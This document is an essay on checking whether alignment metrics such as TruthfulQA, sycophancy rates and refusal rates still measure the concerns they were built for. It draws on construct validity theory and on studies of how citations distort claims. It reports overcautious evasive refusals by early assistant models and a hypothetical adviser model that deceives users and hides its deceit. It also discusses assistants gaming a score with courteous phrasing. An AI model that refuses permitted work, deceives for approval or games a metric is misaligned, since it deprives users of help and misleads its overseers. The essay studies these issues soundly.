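# Checking whether alignment metrics still measure the concerns they were created for

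## What links a metric to a requirement, and how the link breaks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and avoid doing harm. The properties that matter most, such as honesty, are hard to observe directly. Researchers therefore give a language model a fixed set of prompts, grade its replies by a fixed rule, and report a number, such as the share of questions it answered truthfully or the share of harmful requests it declined. A metric is such a number together with the dataset and scoring rule that produce it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset and metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods.

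People outside the field also rely on these numbers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) observes that developers cite them in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), auditors use them to advise on deployment, and regulators increasingly build them into risk assessment. Few of these readers see the prompts. They see a name and a percentage, and assume the percentage still relates to the concern that prompted the metric.

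### From a worry to a published claim

Several steps separate a concern from the metric meant to measure it. Suppose a company learns that its help assistant has been talking down to customers, and that some of them gave up before anyone solved their problem. The company's researchers then build a "politeness to users" score.

1. The worry: a contemptuous assistant drives away the people who most need help.
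2. The requirement, which is what the system must do or avoid to answer the worry, in words that mention no test: the assistant must not treat a user with contempt, even a user who is confused, angry or wrong.
3. The construct, which is the attribute that the score should reflect: politeness, by which the researchers mean a tendency to treat users with respect.
4. The operationalization, which is the choice of tasks, prompts and scoring rule that turns the construct into a number: 500 customer messages, half of them irritable, and a second language model that grades each reply. A reply earns 1 if it contains a courteous expression (a greeting, thanks, an apology) and no insult, and 0 otherwise.
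5. The score: 460 of 500, or 92%.
6. The published claim: "The assistant treats users with respect."

The link between the metric and the requirement weakens at nearly every step. A reply that thanks the customer warmly and then remarks that most people manage this unaided is courteous but contemptuous, and it still scores 1. A blunt, correct answer with no greeting scores 0, though hardly anyone would take offence. The grading model also makes mistakes, and 500 messages in English to one company are weak evidence for a claim about users in general.

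Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use a shorter chain of phenomenon, task, metric and claim in their review of 445 language-model benchmarks. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. This chain works well for a capability, but for an alignment metric it leaves out an earlier step, the choice of which phenomenon, or construct, to measure in response to a concern. When a worry about contempt leads someone to measure "politeness", a check that starts with politeness cannot show whether that was a bad choice. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that in research generally, a poor choice of construct lowers the chance of operationalizing it well, however careful the later statistics.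 *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the result in safety testing as a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety and numbers stand in for the replies.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended concept. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers testing for anxiety or hostility had no independent measure to check their tests against.

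Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume that test performance reflects. They argued that defending a test requires setting out a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that connect the construct to other constructs and to observations. For the politeness score, the network might include the predictions that an instruction to be curt lowers the score, that customers who receive high-scoring replies complain less, and that reply length alone does not affect the score. Predictions that hold support interpreting the score as a measure of politeness, and repeated failures count against that interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl wanted a statement of how valid a test is for a construct, rather than a simple verdict of "valid".

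Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what test scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who responds and in what setting as well as on the questions. He called validity an evolving property because evidence from one population may not apply to the next. This matters more for AI than it did for schoolchildren because new models replace old ones so quickly.

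Michael Kane, also of the Educational Testing Service, treated validation as the assessment of an argument. The tester states what he wants to infer from the score, lists the assumptions that the inference needs, and looks for evidence on each. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this view to machine learning and write it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

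where $M(F)$ is the measurements of a set of models $F$, $A$ the additional assumptions and $I$ the intended inference. Where the evidence for $A$ is weak, the researcher has to narrow $I$. They take over Kane's picture of a bridge, in which one failed span can invalidate the inference even if the others hold. In the politeness example the span from 500 messages to other messages of the same kind needs only ordinary statistics. The weak span runs from courteous expressions to respect.

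*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter and simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are not enough to establish this, so research has to examine how the attribute affects the score. If a model's habit of greeting people is unrelated to its patience with angry ones, the 92% combines separate tendencies rather than measuring a single one called politeness. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to draw harmful behaviour out of models, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, and found that such a tendency could not account for the pattern of passes and failures.

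Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's defining validity and Kane's describing how to argue for it. The accounts differ when the test and scores stay the same but the interpretation changes, for example from "treats users with respect" to "is safe for vulnerable users". On Kane's account, the new interpretation needs new evidence because the old argument doesn't cover it. On Borsboom's, the test is as valid for politeness as it was before, and the writer has named the wrong attribute. On either account, a reader should reject the new claim if it rests only on the old evidence, so that decision doesn't require settling which account is right.

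### Four situations that look alike

The complaint that a metric "doesn't measure what it is supposed to" can describe four quite different histories.

The metric may never have measured the construct. Messick named two ways this happens. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the attribute, as the politeness rule leaves out condescension. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also respond to something else, such as a habit of apologizing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the related example of a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, which should not merely measure politeness. The test for both problems is whether, with the original prompts, scoring rule and models, a model that lacked the attribute could have scored high or a model that had it could have scored low. Every test misjudges a few models,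 so the answer is a matter of degree.

A different history leaves the test alone and changes its description. The company's researchers write "courteous phrasing in English customer service". A later paper shortens this to "politeness", another to "respect for users", and a survey files the score under "user safety". Cronbach and Meehl foresaw the trouble. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, then evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Something of the kind happened to ImageNet and GLUE, two influential benchmarks for image recognition and language understanding: claims made on the strength of them came to extend far beyond the tasks their designers had in mind, according to Raji and colleagues. Here one should ask: *would the evidence that supported the founders'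 description of the score also support the later one?*

Optimization can break the link while every description stays accurate to the letter. The company trains its assistant to raise the politeness score, and the assistant learns to open each reply with thanks and close it with an apology. The score reaches 99% and the condescension remains. This is the territory of Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure tends to fail once people make it a target. But training toward a score does not always spoil it. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction that Harold Gulliksen drew about coached pupils: if coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work at school, a test that responds to coaching is a valid measure of that work, and if coaching improves only test-taking, it is a poor one. Hence the question: *when training raised a model's score, did its behaviour outside the test improve as well?*

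Finally, the models may change even if nobody has optimized for the metric. Suppose newer assistants decline more requests, for reasons unrelated to politeness, by saying "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The rule counts the apology, so a high score, which reflected courtesy in older models, now partly reflects a tendency to refuse. *Machine Psychometrics* warns that a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

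Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the standard definition:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y).$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ the attribute, $y$ a given level of it, $g$ the group to which the test-taker belongs, and $F$ the distribution of scores. Test-takers with the same level of the attribute should have the same expected scores, whichever group they belong to. If they don't, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. When the groups are old and new models, we can ask whether an old and a new model with the same level of the attribute would get the same score if neither had been trained toward it. The condition about training excludes differences caused by optimizing for the score. The hard part is establishing that two models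 have the same level of the attribute without relying on the metric being checked.

A metric can fail in several of these ways at once. The politeness rule was weak from the start, and that weakness let training inflate the score and let polite refusals count as courtesy.

### Why a moving score is not yet drift

Construct drift is a change over time in what a metric measures, or in what people say it measures, while its name stays the same. A new description of the metric, optimization, or a change in the models can cause it. The term does not cover a metric that was bad from the beginning.

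Language testing uses the term more narrowly. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) applies it to English examinations whose tasks still assume unaided writing and speaking, although AI tools have changed the abilities people need in study and work. Such an examination can keep its reliability, rater agreement and correlations with other tests while its scores stop reflecting those abilities, so steady numbers are weak evidence that a measure still works. Measures in other software have had a similar problem. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) cites media platforms that treat time spent on an item as a sign of its relevance, a relationship that shifts when connections and devices become faster.

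Changing scores are just as poor a sign that the link has broken. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed trust benchmarks across successive releases in four lines of open-source chat models. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a well-known truthfulness test, the changes from one release to the next had a standard deviation of 11.72 percentage points. The paper calls this "drift", but it means drift in the scores, and it adds that its labels track benchmark proxies and not the underlying constructs. The models may have become more or less truthful, and a working metric would register that change.

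Saturation, when nearly all current models score near the top, causes a similar confusion. Stewart and colleagues examined four datasets in HELM Safety, a public comparison of models on safety tests, and found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of them. Those three can no longer separate the models in that pool, though the researchers point out that the datasets may still measure weaker models well. Saturation also makes it harder to check for drift, because scores that barely vary leave little to analyse.

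### What a broken link costs the reader of a safety claim

Khan and Hadfield-Menell show how much a safety metric can depend on its scoring procedure, which readers never see. They took five safety benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI providers. Thirteen open-source models answered each benchmark's prompts once, and all five benchmarks' scoring procedures graded every reply. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own procedure rated 97% of replies unsafe, while StrongREJECT's rated about 45% unsafe and JailbreakBench's about 12%. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench requires specific harmful detail, and a reader who sees only "unsafe rate" cannot know which standard a developer has used.

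The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations of prompts and scoring, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. The choice of benchmark can therefore most easily mislead a buyer choosing among middling models. A shared label does not help much either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that benchmarks with the same safety label rank models less consistently than benchmarks with the same capability label. The paper does not attribute this to poor construction, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

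Only 53.4% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues presented any evidence of construct validity, so readers cannot assume that a benchmark's creators checked whether it measures what it is meant to. Even when they did, evidence from the time of release cannot cover how later writers, developers and models affect the metric.

Three alignment metrics have been used long and widely enough for their links to the original requirements to weaken. TruthfulQA began as a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions, but later papers often cite it as a test of general factual accuracy. Sycophancy rates group many behaviours under one name, from praising a user's bad poem to dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Refusal rates were introduced to help prevent harm, but they can end up counting declined requests whether or not the requests were harmful.

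## Writing down what the metric was created for

To tell whether one of these three metrics has drifted, a reader needs to know what it was created to measure. The first step is therefore to write a requirement statement, which briefly records the worry behind the metric, the supposed cause of that worry, the systems it concerned and the predictions the metric's creators made. Someone who skips this step will compare today's metric with their own idea of honesty or safety, and will find a gap whether or not the metric has drifted.

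The statement of the metric's purpose draws on the paper that introduced the metric and on the earlier writings that the concern came from. It leaves out later papers that use the metric, because the check will test their descriptions of it.

### Filling in the statement

The statement has six entries, and the requirement itself comes last.

1. The feared failure: what would go wrong, and for whom. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, list three such failures in their introduction, which is where most papers put them.
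2. The supposed cause: why the founders expected systems to fail in this way. This needs its own entry because founders can be right about a failure and wrong about its cause.
3. The systems in scope: the kind of model, how people trained it, and how they use it.
4. The predictions: what the scores should show if the founders were right. It matters whether they made a prediction before or after seeing results.
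5. The stated exclusions: what the founders said the metric does not cover. These often sit in a limitations or ethics section at the end, where they are easy to miss.
6. The original scoring rule, in enough detail for a stranger to grade a reply, including a reply that declines to answer. Small departures matter. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran TruthfulQA within months of its release and at first used what they later called a "very non-standard formulation of the task". They corrected it after Lin and her co-authors pointed out the error.

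The requirement should then fit in one sentence that lets someone who has never seen the dataset judge a system's behaviour. "The model should resist adversarial questions" fails this test because it only describes the dataset. Each entry should include the supporting sentence from the source and its date, because authors add appendices and corrections to papers after release.

### What founding papers leave undefined

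Sometimes the paper that introduced a metric doesn't clearly define what it was meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. This implies that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, and the review's example is "harmlessness", the concept behind refusal rates. The review covers papers from leading conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about metrics that came from company reports and essays.

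Reused data adds another difficulty, because a question keeps the limits of the purpose it was written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues say that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. However, their results section gives 38.2% for exams and other existing sources, and 42.6% for existing benchmarks alone, so the combined share must be at least 42.6%. When a benchmark reuses data, its requirement statement has to cover the older dataset's purpose as well as the new one's.

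The review ends in eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out;
- measure that phenomenon and nothing else;
- choose test items that represent the whole task;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare results on the old and new versions;
- prepare for contamination, which happens when test items leak into training data;
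- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the benchmark's construct validity.

A paper that followed this advice would give the exclusions and the scoring rule in nearly usable form, but it could still omit the feared failure and its cause. The checklist does ask authors to justify a benchmark's relevance with real-world applications, but they can describe how a metric is used without stating the worry that prompted it.

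### Three metrics at their founding

TruthfulQA has one founding paper, but the worry about sycophancy and the early tests for it came from different sources. The worry goes back to AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, and the early tests came from Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives the same history of the term.

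The aims behind refusal rates appear in three papers from the AI company Anthropic. Askell and her co-authors set the goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., April 2022) described training models toward two parts of that goal. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., December 2022) revised the approach.

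| Entry | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy rates | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The system must not tell people falsehoods, including falsehoods that many people believe. | The system must not put people's approval ahead of the truth or their interests, even when they cannot check its work. | The system must not help people do harm, and must help with what is harmless. |
| Feared failure | Models mislead users by accident, stay too unreliable for medicine or law, or help fraudsters. | Powerful models lie, hide bad news and leave people worse off. | Models assist dangerous acts or produce offensive text. By 2022, also: models dodge sensitive questions. |
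| Supposed cause | Training to imitate human text favours false answers that people often write. | Training rewards the approval of evaluators who make mistakes. | Training for helpfulness alone makes models obey harmful requests. Training for harmlessness makes them evasive. |
| Systems in scope | Language models that answer short questions without seeing examples from the test | Models whose work their evaluators cannot judge; in the 2022 tests, the language models of the day | General-purpose text assistants |
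| Predictions | Larger models are less truthful. Paraphrased questions draw the same falsehoods. | Approval stays high while real outcomes worsen. Punishing deceit may only teach concealment. | Helpfulness and harmlessness pull against each other in training. |
| Exclusions | Long texts, extended conversations, specialist fields | Models that please people only to pursue other goals later | Security measures outside the assistant; no fixed list of harms |
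| Original scoring rule | People judge whether each answer avoids asserting a falsehood, and separately whether it informs. | None in the essay. Later papers describe the 2022 opinion test as a proportion of sycophantic replies. | Crowdworkers compare two replies. From December 2022, evasive replies lose to equally harmless ones that explain. |

### TruthfulQA: a broad worry and a narrow test

Lin and her co-authors distinguished two reasons a model might say something false. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Other falsehoods come from learning human text too well. A model may answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because people so often write this. Lin and colleagues called such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer with high likelihood on the model's training text. Larger models should make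 fewer errors like the multiplication one and more imitative falsehoods.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, in 38 categories, all written to draw out imitative falsehoods, but the three concerns in its introduction cover false statements of any kind. The test was therefore narrower than those concerns from its release, so this gap is an original limit and not a result of drift. TruthfulQA also states that a strong score does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialist field.

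The main task was to write a full-sentence answer, with a multiple-choice version as an extra. Human evaluators gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score between 0 and 1. An answer counted as truthful if it scored at least 0.5. "I have no comment" scored 1, so a model could have earned a perfect truth score by giving that reply to every question. For this reason, the evaluators also rated how informative each answer was.

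The headline result is that the best model was truthful on 58% of questions and a human on 94%. The gap widens when informativeness, the second rating, is included. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the human's. The model was the largest GPT-3, which was prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the default prompt, it was truthful on about 20% of questions. The human baseline was a single person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. A requirement statement that recorded only the truthfulness scores would make the best model look much closer to the human than it was.

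The prediction that larger models would be less truthful needs similar care. As the researchers expected, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one 60 times smaller. But they had selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which by itself would lower that model's score. They did not filter the other 380 questions this way. On these, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 for the second largest, then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest. The trend mostly holds, and it also appears in GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering. Control questions, made by changing one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, also support the prediction, since larger models did better on them.

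An appendix added after the release reports that scores had begun to rise with size among the largest of several newer models. These models had extra help, such as training on human preferences or on a prompt that encouraged honesty. Anthropic's model still showed the original decline when it was not trained on that prompt. The prediction to record is therefore that larger models are less truthful *when developers train them only to imitate text*. Without that condition, someone could mistake the rise in scores for a sign that the metric is broken.

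### Sycophancy: a worry about motives and a test of replies

Cotra's essay describes a hypothetical eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no references to consult, only interviews and work trials. Some candidates are "Sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child cannot tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good, so may well hire a Sycophant.

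The child stands for people who train a model more capable than themselves. Cotra imagined a financial adviser model that wins approval when its customers make money, and so invests their money in Ponzi schemes that appear to pay very well. If people discovered the deceit and penalized it, she thought it unclear whether the model would stop deceiving them or get better at hiding it. She also reported that optimistic researchers expect rewarding honest answers that people can check to make models honest when people can't check, while pessimistic researchers doubt it. An ideal sycophancy metric would help settle that disagreement.

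The essay proposes no metric. Rehani and colleagues summarize the 2022 tests as concerning language models' tendency to repeat back a user's preferred answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) classifies the test from Perez and colleagues as a test of opinion sycophancy, reports the score as a proportion, and filters out replies that take no clear stance. Those details come from later researchers' use of the test, so a careful writer would mark them as second-hand until someone checks them against the 2022 paper.

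Even on this short description, the test differs from the concern in the essay. Cotra's Sycophant deceives people about things they cannot see, whereas a user whose opinion is repeated back to them already knows what that opinion was. Repeating users' opinions might be an early and visible form of approval-seeking. That is a reasonable guess, but it belongs in the statement as an assumption that the metric needs.

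The supposed cause is also in doubt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages, at successive stages of training. Every base model, the version before training on human preferences, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. Training on approval may well explain the second behaviour, but it can't be the original source of the first. A high deference score is therefore weak evidence of the approval-seeking that Cotra had in mind. Her requirement still stands, because a model that misleads people to please them does the same damage whatever the cause.

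### Refusal: a means that became a measure

Askell and her co-authors wrote that an assistant should politely refuse to help with a dangerous act, such as building a bomb, but should make a clear attempt at any task that isn't harmful. Refusal was thus a means of avoiding harm in certain cases. In an appendix, they added that helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to a single criterion if failing to act in a person's best interest always counts as harm. Under that definition, a refusal that leaves someone without help they needed is itself harmful. Askell and her co-authors kept the two criteria separate because they found it easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit.

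In Anthropic's April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues measured the aim using crowdworkers' preferences. The workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two at each turn. They used their own sense of "harmful", a term Bai and colleagues said they did not aim to define. To compare finished models, the researchers converted these preferences into Elo scores, which rise when a model wins pairwise comparisons.

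The researchers soon noticed that a model could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and giving a reply like "I can't answer that". Some of their earlier models had recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. But their workers had been selecting the worse reply, so the data contained plenty of examples of what to avoid and little guidance on how to respond well.

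By December, the researchers had made removing evasive replies one of their stated aims. *Constitutional AI* observes that an assistant which answers everything with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. The researchers now told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless became much smaller than in the April paper. The researchers believed the new instruction had raised the helpful-only model's score and lowered the other's, though they had also switched to a different group of workers. Within eight months, much the same team had changed what its "harmlessness" score measured, and had recorded the change plainly.

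In both 2022 papers, the main measure of harmlessness was a comparison between replies, which a refusal could win or lose. Counting refusals is a different way to measure harmlessness, and anyone who does so today has to show separately that the count measures the original concern.

### When the sources disagree or the motive comes late

Founding sources may only seem to conflict. The polite refusal of 2021 is compatible with the dislike of evasion in December 2022, because the later assistant still declines to help with harmful requests but has to engage with the person and explain why. The April and December instructions do disagree about whether a bare "I can't answer that" is good enough. That reply could win a comparison against any more harmful one under the April instructions, but would lose to an equally harmless explanation under the December ones. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges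 in a footnote that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts.

When sources conflict like this, it is better to keep both versions, with their dates, and run the later checks against each than to use only the earliest. Using only the earliest prevents people from choosing whichever version favors their metric, but it can also tie them to the vaguest one. Keeping both gives a metric two chances to pass, so the person doing the check should decide *before looking at any scores* which version a given safety claim depends on. If a model's refusals satisfy the April version and fail the December one, they should report both results.

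Cotra's essay and the 2022 tests present a different problem, because the essay describes a motive and the tests a behaviour. The statement can include both by taking the requirement from the essay, describing the tests as an operationalization of one small part of it, and noting the gap between the two.

When a term remains contested, Bean and colleagues suggest defining what does not count. Their example is that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. This also works well for alignment metrics. For example, declining a harmless request does not count as harm prevention, and agreeing with a user who is right does not count as sycophancy.

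A motive may also be published only after the metric is in use. People explain past choices in light of how they turned out, so a motive published late needs evidence from the time of the original work, such as instructions to raters or complaints about early results. The December case against evasion has that evidence, because the April paper had already described the problem and the wish for a "hostage negotiator". Without such evidence, the statement of the metric's purpose should label the motive as retrospective. A retrospective motive can justify a new metric, but it can't show that the old one drifted from an aim nobody had yet written down.

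Two people should fill in the statement separately and compare their entries. When pairs of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If trained readers differ that much over what a benchmark paper contains, one person's reading of a founding text is a poor baseline for the rest of the check. The entries on which the two readers differ are also likely to be the ones that later researchers could most easily reinterpret.

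## Tracing how later papers describe the metric

Once two readers have agreed on a requirement statement, they can use citation-history analysis to compare it with what later researchers say the metric measures. An analyst collects papers that cite the metric, samples them by year, finds the sentence in each that describes what the metric measures, and codes that sentence against the requirement statement. This shows when any change in the description occurred, and often which paper introduced it. Testing whether the scores still reflect the original concern is a separate task that requires data from models.

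### How claims change along a chain of citations

The method comes from medicine. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, asked why specialists believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also injures muscle in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. He searched 766 papers, found 242 with statements about the claim, and recorded the 675 citations attached to those statements. He marked which papers contained original data and whether each citation supported the claim. A colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers, including every one with original data.

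Four papers whose data supported the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to original data. Six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim shared the other 6%, though nobody had refuted them.

Greenberg named several ways in which citation distorts a claim. In *amplification*, belief in the claim grows because authors cite papers that contain no data on it. In his network, 95% of citation chains passed through four review articles by a single research group. In *transmutation*, a hypothesis comes to be treated as fact through citation alone. One early paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it while stating without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. In *diversion*, the citing author changes what the source means. One study found no β amyloid in three of five patients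 and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim.

Diversion most closely matches what can happen to an alignment metric. A researcher diverts a citation by citing the right paper for a politeness test but describing the test as a measure of user safety. The new description can then spread through amplification, when a survey repeats it to thousands of readers without anyone examining any scores.

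Greenberg studied one belief and did not test whether it was true. He ran a simulation in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network, so selective citation seems to have produced much of the apparent consensus. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a similar pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The only comparative study, which was small and questioned the operation, received two citations, while a 1944 lecture with no relevance to the practice received 14. Treasure concludes that authors must have copied the reference to the lecture from one another. He was sceptical of the operation, but others can check his citation counts.

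*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a larger scale. It traced two claims, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw, through 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support held original data. About 80% of citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, led to documents that had no data or did not contain the number. However, the formula for these two percentages in the methods section counts every document with at least one path to such a source, so a document that cites one good source and one bad one still counts against the claim.

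Puy and colleagues found that a hedged claim ("approximately 70%") turned into a plain fact on 9% of the paths. On about 8%, authors added a hedge that their source lacked, so the two changes nearly cancel out. A search for hardening alone would have missed this. Some authors also kept the number but changed what it measured. They wrote that irrigation *consumes* 70% of water where their source had said *withdraws*, although part of the water withdrawn flows back and others can use it again. Puy and colleagues give examples of this kind of change but no overall count, which would have been useful because it is the kind that matters most for a metric.

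A claim with a bad citation record can still be true. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from available data, they got 18–50% for irrigated grain and 45–90% for water, and both familiar figures fall inside those ranges. Similarly, a citation history can show that researchers began calling a politeness score "user safety" without evidence, but not that the score fails to measure user safety.

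### How much is lost at each step

People chose these cases because they suspected a problem or thought the belief was important, so the cases are weak evidence about ordinary citations. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) measured citation fidelity, or how closely a citing sentence matches the cited work, across about 13 million sentence pairs from many fields.

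They began with some 42 million full-text papers in English and kept sentences that report a finding from a single source. In each cited paper, a trained classifier then picked out the sentences that state results or conclusions. A second model, trained on pairs that people had annotated, scored how well two sentences match, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Authors usually cite a whole paper, so nobody knows which sentence they had in mind. Chen and colleagues therefore took the best match:

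$$F(c, P) = \max_{s \in P} f(c, s),$$

where $c$ is the citing sentence, $P$ the set of result and conclusion sentences in the cited paper, and $f$ the score from 1 to 5. They call this an upper bound because it gives the citing author the benefit of the doubt. Most scores clustered around 3.5.

The score can be high even when a citation changes the original claim. In one of the paper's own examples, a study had found that exposing a fetus to music and its mother's speech "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. In the citing paper, this became the causal claim that such exposure "might prevent" autistic traits. The pair still scored 4.147, which Chen and colleagues present as high fidelity. A shift from "courteous phrasing" to "respect" could easily score high too.

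Chen and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment to test whether intermediate papers spread distortion. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, that cite the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary, a third paper that itself cites the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on fidelity to the original, and they tended to score lower still when the intermediary had been unfaithful. The researchers call this the "telephone effect", after the game in which players whisper a message along a line.

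A drop of 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 is tiny. It could also have other explanations, since authors who cite an intermediary may differ from those who don't in ways that field and year do not capture, and citing a paper doesn't prove that someone read it. The result is still compatible with Greenberg's, because a small average loss can come from many harmless paraphrases and a few chains that go badly wrong. An analyst checking one metric therefore learns little from the average and needs to read that metric's citation chain.

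Later papers often leave out the original scope. Chen and colleagues describe a 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients. By 2017 it had been cited more than 600 times, often as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general, and fewer than 20% of the citing papers mentioned the hospital setting. This is why a requirement statement records which systems are in scope.

Some misdescription is normal at any time. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical journals that put the error rate for quotations at 25.4%, with about half of the errors major. *MyCites* describes a study of 306 ecology citations in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. Even the earliest papers citing a metric will therefore contain some bad descriptions. An analyst who reads only recent papers may mistake ordinary carelessness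 for drift, and so needs to compare papers across years.

### Datasets that change hands

In machine learning, descriptions of a metric can also change because researchers often reuse datasets for new purposes. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied dataset use from 2015 to 2020 in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and results. They grouped papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or facial recognition. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets that other researchers had created for a different task. ImageNet, for example, began as a benchmark for recognizing and locating objects and became a regular benchmark for generating images.

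Use also became more concentrated. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 when they all use a single one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A popular dataset thus acquires many users whose purposes its creators never considered. A dataset borrowed from another task may suit the new one well, but somebody should check that it does.

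Few researchers seem to check whether a standard dataset suits their purpose. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 papers for each of two standard datasets. One was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from the 1990s sorted into 20 topics. They checked whether each paper gave a traceable source, chose a specific version, described the contents, showed an example, and analysed whether the dataset suited its purpose. Of the 15 papers on 20 Newsgroups, 11 gave a source, at least indirectly, one showed an example, and none analysed suitability in depth.

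Cech and colleagues found that one paper credited the dataset to a researcher who credits someone else in his own paper. They also noticed that authors often describe the dataset as having about 20,000 documents. That is true of all three versions in circulation, so readers can't tell which one a paper used.

The review is small, and Cech and colleagues say it is not a systematic survey, since they took the top results from Google Scholar. The other dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and they found its labels well defined, so researchers can cite a sound dataset thoughtlessly. The review does suggest that many papers on a given metric will not describe it at all, and the coding has to allow for that.

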